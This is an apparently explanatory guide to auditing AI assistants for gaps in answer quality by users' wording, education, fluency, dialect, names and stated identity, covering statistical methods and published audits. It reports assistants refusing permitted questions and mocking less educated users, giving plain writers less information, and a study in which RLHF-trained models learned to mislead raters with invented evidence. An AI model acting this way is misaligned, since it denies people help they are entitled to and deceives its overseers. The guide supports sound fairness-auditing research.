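Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, sampled a million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in November 2025. Most were with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to a summary by Anthropic (2026). Claude estimated how many years of schooling a person would need to understand the user's prompts, and how many to understand the replies. The researchers then averaged both estimates for each place, using IP addresses to locate the conversations. The correlation between the two averages was 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across 50 US states. (The states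 appear to include Washington, D.C., but not Wyoming, which the researchers excluded because of abusive traffic.)

Appel and colleagues conclude that Claude tends to give sophisticated replies only to sophisticated prompts. That may be true, but a correlation between averages for places is weak evidence of how Claude treats individuals. The same report contains figures that suggest another explanation:

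| Type of request | Schooling needed for prompts | Schooling needed for replies |
|---|---|---|
| Software development | 13.8 years | 13.8 years |
| Personal life management | 9.1 years | 9.4 years |

Suppose Claude ignored users' wording and replied at the same level to everyone who made the same type of request. In a country where 80% of requests were about software and 20% about personal life, prompts and replies would both average 12.9 years. With the proportions reversed, prompts would average 10.0 years and replies 10.3. Across countries that differed only in this mix, the average levels of prompts and replies would have a correlation of 1, even though Claude treated no one differently because of how they wrote.

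Another result in the report shows how unreliable such averages can be. Claude succeeded less often in countries where prompts required more schooling but more often in US states where they did, although the relationship across states was no longer significant after adjustment for other factors. If averages for places revealed how Claude treats individuals, the relationship should have the same direction across countries and states.

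Claude rated both the prompts and the replies, so the same error could affect both ratings. For example, if Claude overrated technical vocabulary, that could make the correlation look stronger than it is.

Neither years of schooling nor a reading-level formula measures information, so the correlation can't show whether the simpler replies left out anything important.

A more informative log analysis would compare individual conversations about the same narrow question and check the replies for core points. Even then, the users' needs might differ in ways the logs don't record. Logs are most useful for finding realistic wording and topics where a gap seems likely, which the auditor can then use in matched-pair tests.

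### Collect several answers to each prompt

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against reducing the chance variation between answers by lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of words. At temperature zero, a model may always correctly answer a question it would otherwise get right 60% of the time, and never correctly answer one it would otherwise get right 40% of the time. This removes chance from the individual answers but makes scores differ more between questions. In one of Miller's examples, it triples the smallest variance that repeated sampling could achieve. Users also don't normally get answers at temperature zero.

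It is better to keep the ordinary setting and average several answers to each prompt. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that chance variation between answers usually contributed more uncertainty than the choice of questions. On a test of 164 programming problems, two models' overall averages had to differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging several answers reduced this threshold to between two and four points.

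The format of the test can also affect the results. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions from two fairness tests in 22 formats. The formats differed only in how the answer options appeared and whether the model gave its answer or its reasons first. For the typical model and topic, format accounted for 55% to 90% of the variation in scores, depending on the measure. Chance alone would produce about 19% with this number of formats and runs. Some format changes reversed the direction of the apparent bias. An auditor should therefore let the assistant answer freely, as it would for a user, and repeat the main comparison with a few harmless changes to the prompt.

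### Compare within pairs and account for shared questions

Some questions get better answers than others, however people word them. Subtracting one score from the other within each matched pair removes this variation. The auditor then averages the differences and calculates the *standard error*, which measures the uncertainty of that average, by dividing the standard deviation of the differences by the square root of the number of pairs. The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average.

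This calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, but pairs that share an underlying question are not, because a question that produces a large gap with one rewording will probably do so with another. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

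A regression model with *random effects* for questions is one solution. It treats the questions in the audit as a sample from all those that users might ask:

score = average + question's difficulty + (average gap + question's extra gap) × plain wording + chance

"Plain wording" is 1 for the plain version and 0 for the formal one. The difficulty term gives each question its own baseline, like the doctor effect in the lung clinic model. The extra gap term lets wording matter more for some questions than for others. Xu and colleagues included random effects for difficulty but not for the gap. If the gap varies between questions, leaving out the gap term makes the results look more precise than they are. An auditor who draws several names or biographies from a larger set should treat those names or biographies the same way as questions.

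### How many pairs an audit needs

The number of pairs depends on the smallest gap worth detecting and on how much the differences vary. Suppose the auditor wants to detect a gap of 0.12 points, about the size of the literacy effect in *MIRA*, and expects the differences within pairs to have a standard deviation of 0.6. Miller's formula then simplifies to:

pairs = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.6² ÷ 0.12² = 7.84 × 0.36 ÷ 0.0144 = 196

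The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the audit 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real.

Pairing greatly reduces the number of answers an audit needs. If single scores had a standard deviation of 0.9, and scores for the two wordings had a correlation of 0.78, the differences within pairs would have a standard deviation of about 0.6. An auditor who ignored the pairing would need about 880 answers to each wording instead of 196.

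Now suppose that the auditor makes five pairs from each question, and that differences from the same question have a correlation of 0.3. The required number increases by this factor:

1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2

The audit now needs about 432 pairs, from 87 questions. Making more pairs from fewer questions soon stops helping. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of pairs from one question provides only as much information as 3.3 independent pairs, so the audit can't reach 80% power with fewer than 59 questions. With 60, it would need 114 pairs from each.

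Averaging several answers to each version of a question also reduces the number of questions needed. Suppose each pair comes from a different question and two-thirds of the variance (0.24 of the 0.36) is chance variation between answers. With four answers to each version, the variance falls to 0.12 + 0.24 ÷ 4 = 0.18, and the audit needs 98 pairs. The total number of answers doubles from 392 to 784, but generating them usually takes less work than writing and checking more questions. A small pilot can provide the standard deviation and correlation for these calculations.

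### Test many signals and combinations of traits

An auditor who runs independent tests on 20 signals that have no effect has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% level (1 − 0.95²⁰). Two common methods correct for this. The Bonferroni method divides 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit of 5% × rank ÷ number of tests. The auditor reports the result with the largest p-value that is within its limit, and all results ranked before it.

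Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.013, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.20. Without correction, four are significant. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps three and Bonferroni keeps one. Bonferroni is better for supporting an accusation that a specific signal causes harm, and Benjamini–Hochberg is better for choosing signals to investigate further. Both corrections must count every test the auditor ran. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, enforces this by correcting across all comparisons, including any the user might prefer not to report.

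Traits can also have a larger effect together than separately. Poole-Dayan and colleagues, for example, found that accuracy fell most for users with both less education and limited English. Weeber and colleagues tested only ten groups, each defined by one trait, because combining three genders, four ethnicities and three age ranges would have required 36 groups.

Detecting a combined effect takes far more data. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether plain wording lowers one group's score by 0.12 points more than another's. This is a difference between two gaps, each with its own uncertainty. With the same standard deviation of 0.6 and independent pairs, it takes 392 pairs per group, or 784 in all, four times as many as for the single gap. Most auditors should choose one or two combinations in advance and treat any others as exploratory.

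### Report the gap in context

An average gap of 0.12 points on a five-point scale could mean that every answer is slightly worse, or that 12% of answers lose a full point and the rest lose nothing. This is another reason to report the percentage of answers with all the core points.

Readers also need to know how large a difference chance produces. A *null test*, which is part of the method in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, compares two samples that should not differ. For this audit, that means sending the formal version twice and calculating the "gap" between the two sets of answers. If it is clearly different from zero, something is wrong with the procedure. The main results of an invented audit with 196 independent pairs might look like this:

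| Result | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between formal and plain wording | 0.12 points | 0.04 to 0.20 |
| Null test: formal wording sent twice | 0.01 points | −0.06 to 0.08 |
| Typical difference between two answers to the same prompt | 0.39 points | 0.35 to 0.43 |
| Difference between the best and worst models | 0.40 points | 0.30 to 0.50 |
| Difference in answers with all core points (81% and 76%) | 5 percentage points | 0 to 10 |

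Here chance affects any one answer more than wording does, so a single user could never notice the gap. But unlike chance, which affects everyone equally, the gap always disadvantages people who write plainly.

The size of a wording effect relative to the differences between models depends on which models the auditor includes. In *MIRA*, average scores for underinformative simplification ranged from 2.16 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 2.95 for Llama 3.3 70B. The 0.117-point effect of low-literacy wording is about 15% of that range. Without Llama, which scored much worse than the others, the range shrinks to 0.16 points and the effect is about 71% of it. Someone using Llama would gain far more by changing models than by rewording questions, but for someone choosing among the other four, wording matters almost as much as the model.

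The interval matters even more when the audit finds no significant gap. If the estimate is 0.02 points and the standard deviation is 0.6, 30 pairs give an interval from about −0.19 to 0.23, so the audit could easily have missed a gap of 0.12. With 900 pairs, the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.06, which rules out a gap that large. Neither result is significant, but only the second is reassuring. Eloundou and colleagues found no significant differences by gender or race in the quality of GPT-4o mini's answers, and how reassuring that is also depends on how narrow the intervals are.

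To claim that a gap is negligible, the auditor should decide before collecting data how small it would have to be, perhaps 0.10 points in either direction. The claim is justified only if the whole interval lies within those limits.

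## What audits of assistants have found

Several audits have found that assistants give worse answers to people who say they have little schooling, write in plain or halting English, or use a minority dialect. Others, including the largest study of users' names, have found no significant difference. The gaps are mostly small in recent general-purpose models, and the results are hard to compare because researchers have measured the gaps in very different ways.

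### Biographies and refusals in 2024

In 2024, Poole-Dayan and colleagues followed up an early report of "sandbagging", in which models endorsed more misconceptions when users seemed uneducated. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, which their developers have since replaced. The researchers added biographies of the user to 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

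On TruthfulQA, Claude, Llama 3 and GPT-4 were all less accurate when the biography described a less educated person or a non-native speaker of English. On SciQ, Claude's accuracy fell clearly, Llama 3's fell slightly, and GPT-4's small decline could have been due to chance.

Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions without a biography. The researchers coded its language as condescending or mocking in 44% of its refusals to less educated users, and some replies imitated broken English. It declined questions from less educated users from Iran or Russia on subjects including nuclear power, anatomy and women's health. Claude could answer many of the questions it refused, because it answered them correctly for other users.

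The other two models did not refuse less educated foreign users more often than the control. Llama 3 refused these users 1.8% of the time and the control 2.0%. GPT-4 refused almost nobody, with rates of 0.03% for less educated foreign users and 0.19% for the control.

A second experiment, with new biographies of people from the United States, Iran and China, suggests that the results depended heavily on which biographies were used. For users with little education, all three models did worse on SciQ, but only Claude did consistently worse on TruthfulQA. GPT-4's accuracy fell significantly on TruthfulQA with the first set of biographies and on SciQ with the second. For highly educated users, GPT-4 and Llama 3 did about equally well regardless of country, while Claude did worse for Iranians.

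Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the work in conference proceedings in March 2026. Their biographies of highly educated people from the three countries were more natural than the machine-written caricatures mentioned earlier, because the researchers adapted them from biographies of real doctoral students. These more natural biographies produced smaller differences, but they didn't include anyone with little education, so the result doesn't show how much the caricatures mattered.

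### Plain wording in health questions

Xu and colleagues looked for answers that are correct but incomplete, which multiple-choice questions can't reveal. Their 60 questions cover nine areas of medicine, including pregnancy, heart disease, mental health and allergies. All are low-risk requests for information, such as who should get a vaccine, and none involves self-harm or an acute crisis.

The eight versions of each question differ in language (English or Chinese), formality and technical vocabulary. Each version has three openings and three framings. In one framing the user adds nothing, in another they cite an authority such as a medical association's guidelines, and in the third they say they know the assistant isn't a doctor. Xu and colleagues sent all 4,320 prompts to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Llama 3.3 70B, and collected 21,600 answers. They used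 no system prompt and set the temperature to zero, so the conditions differed somewhat from a consumer app's.

The differences were in how much information the answers contained, not in refusals or factual errors. The table gives the average effect of each change to the prompt. All three scales run from 1 to 5, and higher scores are worse.

| Change to the prompt | Underinformative simplification | Incompleteness | Lack of actionable advice |
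|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instead of technical wording | +0.117 | +0.099 | +0.078 |
| Casual instead of formal style | −0.003 | −0.015 | −0.039 |
| Chinese instead of English | −0.145 | −0.154 | −0.113 |
| Citing an authority | +0.044 | +0.044 | +0.015 |
| "I know you are not a doctor" | +0.035 | +0.016 | +0.039 |

Plain wording made answers less informative, while a casual style made almost no difference. In formal prompts, the effect of plain wording on simplification was between 0.08 and 0.19 points for every model in both languages, which is small compared with the 0.79-point gap between the best and worst models.

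Results varied a lot around the average. Depending on the model, 17% to 26% of plain prompts got an answer at least one point worse than the matching technical prompt did, and 1% to 3% got one at least two points worse. These figures can mislead because Xu and colleagues don't report how many plain prompts got a better answer.

GPT-5.4's answer to the plain version was one point worse in 510 of 2,160 pairs and at least two points worse in another 53, a total of at least 616 points, or 0.285 per pair. But the average difference across all pairs was only 0.158 points, so other pairs must have favored the plain version by a total of about 275 points, or 0.127 per pair. If most of those pairs differed by a single point, plain wording led to a worse answer in about 26% of pairs and a better one in roughly 13%.

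Four of the five models gave more informative answers in Chinese than in English, and the fifth, Llama, did the reverse. The difference was largest for GPT-5.4. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-5.4's scores over the three openings, the English version was clearly worse in 36% of comparisons and the Chinese version in 4%. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that English speakers get the best answers, although a GPT model judged every answer and may have been stricter in one language.

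Citing an authority raised simplification by 0.116 points in English, as much as plain wording did, but lowered it slightly in Chinese. This effect is harder to explain. If models told users less because the users seemed to know little, someone who refers to medical guidelines should get more information. Perhaps the citation leads a model to summarize the guideline and omit the background. Whatever the reason, fairly innocent changes to a prompt can produce effects of this size.

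Xu and colleagues also tested two models specialized for medicine, and both still had the problem. HuatuoGPT-3-32B averaged 2.40 on simplification, slightly worse than most of the general models. Llama3-Med42-8B averaged 3.12, worse than all of them, and 45% of its Chinese answers and 24% of its English ones had severe omissions.

The researchers also ran the five general models on 300 real posts from Reddit and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. Models that did badly on the invented questions in a given language tended to do badly on the real ones too, with rank correlations from 0.71 to 0.87. This supports using the audit to rank models, but it doesn't show that people who write plainly get less information, because the test compared models and languages, not kinds of writer.

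### Do plain questions ask for less?

Answers to plain prompts may have contained less information partly because those prompts asked for less. Xu and colleagues scored answers to all versions of a question against the same checklist, so an answer could lose points for omitting something that appeared only in the technical version.

Their published examples give this objection some support. The rabies question keeps its meaning in translation. One version asks for the "prerequisite criteria" for a ten-day observation method and the other asks what conditions "need to be met" for a ten-day watch-and-wait approach, so the same answer would satisfy both. The vaccine and anxiety questions have the flaws described earlier. The casual, plain Chinese version of the anxiety question is even less specific. It asks how to tell whether one is always worried, what such a self-check covers and how to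 score it, but it doesn't name the questionnaire or give its number of items, so an assistant could reasonably describe a different one.

Questions about biological mechanisms are especially hard to match between technical and plain wording. Three of the five sample questions are of this kind, including one about how mast cells release histamine during an attack of hives. Rewriting that question without technical terms removes much of what it asks about.

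Mismatches could in principle account for the whole effect. If half the questions were badly matched and the other half showed no gap, an average gap of only 0.23 points on the badly matched ones would produce the overall gap of 0.117. The consistency across five models doesn't rule this out, because all five received the same rewritten questions.

Some evidence suggests that part of the gap is real. Plain wording also reduced the amount of actionable advice, which leaving out an explanation of a mechanism wouldn't directly do. One answer omitted the glycemic index cut-off, which people need however they phrase the question. The gap is therefore probably partly real and partly an artifact of the measurement, in unknown proportions. Xu and colleagues have published their prompts and checklists, so another team could discard the mismatched pairs and rescore the rest on core points alone.

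A second test of plain wording measured something different from the first, though their results appear to conflict. Yun and colleagues, whose study of positive and negative questions appeared earlier, also rewrote some of their questions about treatments at roughly a fifth-grade reading level. A question about "adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy" for "uterine carcinosarcoma" became a considerably broader one about "treatment after surgery" for "womb cancer". They asked each question twice and checked whether the two answers agreed on what the evidence showed. The answers agreed 76.1% of the time for technical questions and 75.5% for plain ones, which was not a significant difference (p = .86).

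This shows that plain wording didn't make the models' conclusions less stable. But Yun and colleagues compared answers to plainly worded questions only with each other, and did the same for technical ones, so a model that always told plain writers less could score just as well. The models also had little room to tell anyone less, because every prompt included the same research summaries and a request for an answer of about 150 words.

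### Fluency and dialect

People who write in a second language may use simple words, make mistakes or organize a request poorly. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tried to separate these aspects of fluency. They started with real requests for writing help, such as drafting a message or summarizing or editing a text. A language model translated the Chinese requests into English at set skill levels, from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent), in content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). The resulting dataset, FABLE, contains 190,911 prompts. The researchers sent a random sample of 5,000 to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

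A model judge then scored each response's quality from 1 to 5, using a good translation of the original request to avoid penalizing responses for a bad translation. Each additional point for one aspect of the prompt's fluency was associated with a response score 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. For comparison, a tenfold increase in model size was associated with an increase of about 0.21 points. If the relationship is linear, raising the most influential aspect from its lowest level to its highest would improve a response by about 0.42 points, as much as using a model a hundred times larger.

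The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their responses, but prompts with better-developed content, clearer organization and wider vocabulary got responses that were stronger in the same ways. Someone who uses an assistant to make up for limited English may therefore get a text that is correct but plainer than the one a fluent writer would get.

The effect of content is weak evidence about fairness, because content includes how relevant and well developed the ideas in the prompt are. A prompt at the lowest level may be vague or off topic, and no assistant could respond to it as well as to a clear one. Mechanics, which was also among the aspects with the largest effects, is a better test because a misspelled request usually means the same thing as a correct one. However, when Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of real requests with similar meanings, better grammar was unexpectedly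 associated with slightly worse responses.

The measurements are fairly rough. People who checked 100 of the translations gave them an average of 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, and the judge's quality scores correlated at 0.55 with human scores. The audit also covered only writing tasks. It measured overall quality, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a response contained less information.

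Dialect produced the largest gap in any of these audits. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*. They took questions that Amazon had suggested or had reported shoppers asking, and used a rule-based program to convert them into African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. They also made versions without capitals, without punctuation and with typing errors, then typed all 720 prompts into Amazon's app by hand.

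Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to those in standard American English. It also asked for clarification or claimed to lack information more often when questions were in Indian or Singaporean English. Typing errors generally widened these differences.

Leaving out "is", as speakers of African American and Singaporean English often do ("This jacket machine washable?"), had an especially large effect. Rufus gave wrong answers to 25 of 36 product questions without the verb (69%), but to only 6 of 108 with it (6%). It typically searched for other jackets instead of consulting the page for the jacket in question. Rufus may have processed the question as a list of search terms.

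These 144 prompts appear to come from only six underlying questions, so 69% is a very uncertain estimate of how often Rufus would fail on other questions. The program also left many Chicano English prompts identical to the standard ones, and it changed some Appalachian prompts so much that the researchers had to generate them again. Harvey and colleagues therefore describe their results as evidence of bias against text in a dialect, not against the people who speak it.

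Even so, this is a serious and easily reproduced fault. Rufus misunderstood the question, whereas the models in the health audit understood most of theirs but gave less information. This fault may also be easier to correct than the one in the health audit. Harvey and colleagues suggest training Rufus to handle common grammatical patterns such as the missing verb.

### Names and stated identities

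OpenAI's study of names is the largest of these audits and the closest to ordinary use. Eloundou and colleagues used about 1.1 million English prompts from ChatGPT Plus subscribers for their name swaps. They had GPT-4o rate GPT-4o mini's answers in a random sample of chats for nine qualities, including accuracy, clarity and completeness, and found no statistically significant differences by gender or race.

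This result deserves considerable weight because the requests were real and completeness is close to informativeness. In a separate search for differences in style, the researchers used 100,000 random prompts, enough for differences of less than one percentage point to be statistically significant. If the comparison of quality used a similar number, it could have detected quite small gaps. However, the judge rated answers to all kinds of requests without a list of required points to check them against, so it could have overlooked a missing threshold or warning.

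Names did affect some individual answers. One user had asked for "5 simple projects for ece", an abbreviation that can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. How often ChatGPT chose each meaning depended on whether the user's name was Ashley or Anthony. The difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some". An engineer named Ashley who is given early childhood projects gets no useful information, but such cases are too rare to have much effect on an average over all chats, so an auditor looking for effects of names could reasonably focus on ambiguous requests.

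The null result also covers only names and first messages, not how people write or what they ask next.

A direct statement of identity is a stronger signal than a name. In *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?*, Callihoo, Singh and colleagues (2026) took 50 questions about depression, anxiety, self-esteem and breakups from a public counseling site. They used three versions of each question: the original, one that began with a statement that the user was straight, and one that began with a statement such as "I am a lesbian." In March 2026 they put each version to ChatGPT 5.3 three times in separate chats and coded the 450 answers by hand. They counted a behavior as present if it occurred in any of the three answers to a prompt.

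| Behavior, out of 50 questions | No identity stated | Straight | LGBTQIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Incomplete answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mention of the user's identity | 1 | 2 | 39 |
| Unnecessary focus on identity | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Discriminatory treatment | 0 | 0 | 2 |

ChatGPT mentioned the identity of LGBTQIA+ users far more often, but it almost always addressed their question. In the one incomplete case, a lesbian mother asked how to help her daughter, who had severe depression and obsessive thoughts. ChatGPT comforted the mother and offered to give practical strategies. When the same question did not mention her identity, it gave practical advice straight away. This clear loss of information shows how a participation gap could begin, since the mother had to ask again for the advice.

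One incomplete answer in 50 is not enough to establish a pattern, since the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 11%. Callihoo and colleagues also recorded completeness only as yes or no, so an answer that addressed the main concern but left out one useful point probably counted as complete. Their test would have missed most of the small omissions found in the health audit.

The extra attention to identity could make an answer less relevant. One gay man asked why he could no longer laugh, and ChatGPT suggested social pressure and past rejection as possible reasons, although he had mentioned neither. These suggestions rest on an assumption about gay men, though some users might find them helpful. The answers to the other two versions of his question contained no similar suggestions.

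One error occurred when a woman who had not stated her sexual orientation asked whether her medication could be making her hear voices. ChatGPT answered as if she had said she was bisexual. The researchers opened a new chat for each prompt but kept the app's default settings. ChatGPT's memory can carry details between chats, so information from another test may have affected the answer. Auditors of consumer apps should turn off memory or use a new account, unless they are testing memory.

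### How the findings compare

The table lists one main result from each audit. The sizes are not directly comparable, even where two audits used a five-point scale.

| Audit | User signal | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poole-Dayan and colleagues | Biography of a less educated foreigner | Refusals by Claude 3 Opus | 11%, compared with 3.6% without a biography |
| Xu and colleagues | Plain wording | Underinformative simplification, 1 to 5 | 0.117 points worse |
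| Yun and colleagues | Plain wording | Agreement between two answers to one question | 75.5%, compared with 76.1%; not significant |
| Zhou and colleagues | Less fluent English | Overall quality, 1 to 5 | 0.04 to 0.14 points worse per level of fluency |
| Harvey and colleagues | Missing "is" | Wrong answers about a product | 69%, compared with 6% |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Name | Nine ratings of quality | No significant difference |
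| Callihoo and colleagues | Stated LGBTQIA+ identity | Incomplete answers | 1 of 50, compared with none |

Assistants may give less information when a signal suggests limited education or knowledge, while signals of gender, race or sexual orientation may have more effect on tone and choice of examples. This may explain the findings better than the strength of the signal does. Strength could explain why names, a weak signal, made no measurable difference to quality while the heavy-handed biographies made a large one. But the statements of sexual orientation were also explicit, and they changed what ChatGPT talked about much more than how completely it answered.

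The evidence for this explanation is thin. No single audit compared both kinds of signal using the same questions and a content checklist, and the effect of citing an authority in the health audit is evidence against it. Still, the explanation gives an auditor with limited time a reason to test plain wording and stated education before names.

### From refusal to omission?

The 2024 and 2026 audits used different tests as well as different models, so comparing them can't establish whether assistants have shifted from refusing disadvantaged users to leaving things out of their answers. The 2024 audit used multiple-choice questions, where an answer can only be right, wrong or missing, so it could not detect information left out of an answer. The health audit could detect such omissions, but it used only low-risk questions, which give an assistant little reason to refuse, and it contained no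 biographies.

Llama 3.3 70B, from December 2024, was the oldest general-purpose model in the health audit, and it refused no more often than the newer models did. The lack of refusals is therefore at least partly due to the questions. Llama also left out the most information overall, so omission is not a new problem.

The gap between plain and technical wording also does not seem to be shrinking as models improve. GPT-5.4 gave much more informative answers than Llama on average, but plain wording worsened its simplification score by 0.158 points, compared with 0.100 for Llama. The difference between the two gaps may be due to chance.

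Claude's refusals in 2024 and the omissions in 2026 can be put on roughly the same scale by counting a refusal as 5, the worst score for simplification, and an ordinary answer as 2.3. Claude refused less educated foreign users about 7.4 percentage points more often than the control, which would raise their average score by 0.074 × (5 − 2.3), or about 0.20 points. The 2026 gap from plain wording was 0.117 points, a little under 60% as large by this rough measure. It is also harder for users to notice, because a person who gets a refusal knows that something is missing.

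None of these audits covers a leading commercial assistant released since mid-2026. The newest that researchers tested were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.3, all from the first half of that year. To find out whether the problem has changed, researchers could give current models the 2024 biographies, ask for free-text responses, and score the answers for refusals and core points. Running the same test on the 2024 models that are still available would show how much of the apparent change comes from the assistants and how much from the tests.

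## Find out whether preference training widens or narrows the gap

When an audit finds a gap, preference training is an obvious possible cause, because whoever chooses between the answers may favor different ones for different users. But it could also shrink a gap that the model learned earlier. Researchers have looked for both effects in dialect, stereotypes and hiring decisions. Comparing how informative the answers to different users are before and after preference training would show whether it widens or narrows the gap, but apparently nobody has published that comparison.

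### From raters' choices to the assistant's answers

Developers usually train a reward model with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns paired comparisons into scores. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

Only the difference between the scores matters, and it equals the natural logarithm of the raters' odds. If 60% of raters choose A, the odds are 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 and the scores differ by ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

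Developers then train the assistant to make this quantity as large as possible:

average score − β × drift

Drift is the average logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability of an answer and the starting model's. The penalty weight β determines how much drift costs. The best possible solution has a known form:

trained probability of y ∝ starting probability of y × e^(r(x, y) ÷ β)

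The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", since the probabilities of all answers to a prompt must add up to 1. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), a common method that needs no separate reward model, aims for the same solution. When there are only two possible answers, the formulas combine into a simple rule:

trained odds = starting odds × (raters' odds)^(1 ÷ β)

Suppose an assistant can answer a medical question completely, with all four core points, or give a short answer with only two. Before preference training it gives each answer half the time, however the user words the question. Raters prefer the short answer in 60% of comparisons for plainly worded prompts and in 30% for technical ones. With a penalty weight of 0.2, the exponent is 5:

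plain wording: (0.6 ÷ 0.4)^5 = 7.6, so the assistant gives the short answer 88% of the time

technical wording: (0.3 ÷ 0.7)^5 = 0.014, so it gives the short answer 1% of the time

A difference of 30 percentage points among raters became 87 percentage points in the assistant's behavior. Plain writers and technical writers both averaged 3.0 core points before training. Afterwards, plain writers averaged 2.2 and technical writers almost 4.0.

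The size of the effect depends heavily on the penalty weight:

| Penalty weight β | Short answer to plain prompts | Short answer to technical prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 0.02% |

At a weight of 1, the assistant reproduces the raters' split. At lower weights, it favors the majority's choice more often than the raters did, so the 40% of raters who wanted plain writers to get the complete answer have little influence. That is a serious loss if they are the raters who most resemble plain writers.

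These preference figures are invented, and real training rarely reaches the best possible solution. The example shows how a modest difference in raters' choices could grow, but it doesn't estimate the size of the effect in any real assistant.

### How preference training could widen the gap

The example assumes that raters favor shorter answers to plainly worded questions. They might, because they judge answers on behalf of someone else and may imagine that a person who writes plainly wants reassurance. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) points out that raters are often unrepresentative of users and that developers disclose little about who the raters are.

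The rater may be a model rather than a person. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) examined four chat models. Llama 2 Chat had learned from human preferences, and the other three had learned from preferences supplied by GPT-4. In either case, the crucial number is how often the rater prefers the less informative answer for each wording, and none of these studies measured that.

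Reward models can also add preferences of their own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested this with 100 questions about language technology, using pairs of answers that differed in how vague they were. Reward models chose the vague answer more often than people did. This fault could make everyone's answers worse, but it would widen a gap only if it were stronger for some users' prompts.

Raters also can't reward what they can't check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Paid raters had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and ten minutes for each program. In one test, the reward model was trained on ordinary users' votes between chatbot answers. Training with it raised raters' approval of the answers by 9.4 percentage points but barely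 improved accuracy. Raters accepted 70% of the wrong answers, up from 47% before training. For programs, the share of wrong ones they accepted rose by about 18 points. The trained model learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

An omission is probably harder to notice than an error, because everything in the answer is true. A rater who doesn't know about the 180/120 threshold has no reason to prefer the blood pressure answer that includes it. But Wen and colleagues studied errors rather than omissions, and they didn't vary who was asking. Overlooked omissions would widen a gap only if raters missed them more often in answers to plain questions.

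Research on dialect offers more direct evidence. A reward model may judge answers less accurately when the text is in a dialect that was rare in its training data. Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used rules to convert both the prompts and the answers into African American Language (also called African American English). All 17 models picked the better answer less often after the conversion. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

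A reward model can create a gap this way without penalizing a dialect itself. Suppose raters prefer the complete answer to the incomplete one 70% of the time, however users write. If the assistant starts out equally likely to give either answer and the penalty weight is 0.2, after training it gives the complete answer 99% of the time. If the reward model's scores for the two answers are only half as far apart when prompts are in a dialect, users who write in that dialect get the complete answer 89% of the time.

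However, a wrong choice in this test doesn't always mean a less informative answer. One prompt asked for help interpreting blood test results, and the benchmark's better answer was a warning that the assistant wasn't designed to give health information. The reward model chose that warning in standard English, but in the converted version it chose an answer that offered to review the results. On another prompt, which asked where to have a sick dog put down, the model wrongly preferred a refusal. The 4-point drop is therefore evidence of worse judgment, but not of a preference for telling these users less.

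The conversion also made the test somewhat artificial, since assistants normally answer in standard English. Mire and colleagues also compared scores for about 2,400 human-written pairs. Nine reward models scored the African American Language versions significantly higher and six scored them lower, although these texts were mostly tweets with no prompt.

Results from newer reward models are just as mixed. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested ten of them on reasoning problems written in both dialects, with the same correct answer in either version. Eight scored the two versions significantly differently. On average they favored standard English for algorithm problems and African American English for logic and planning, but all the effects were small.

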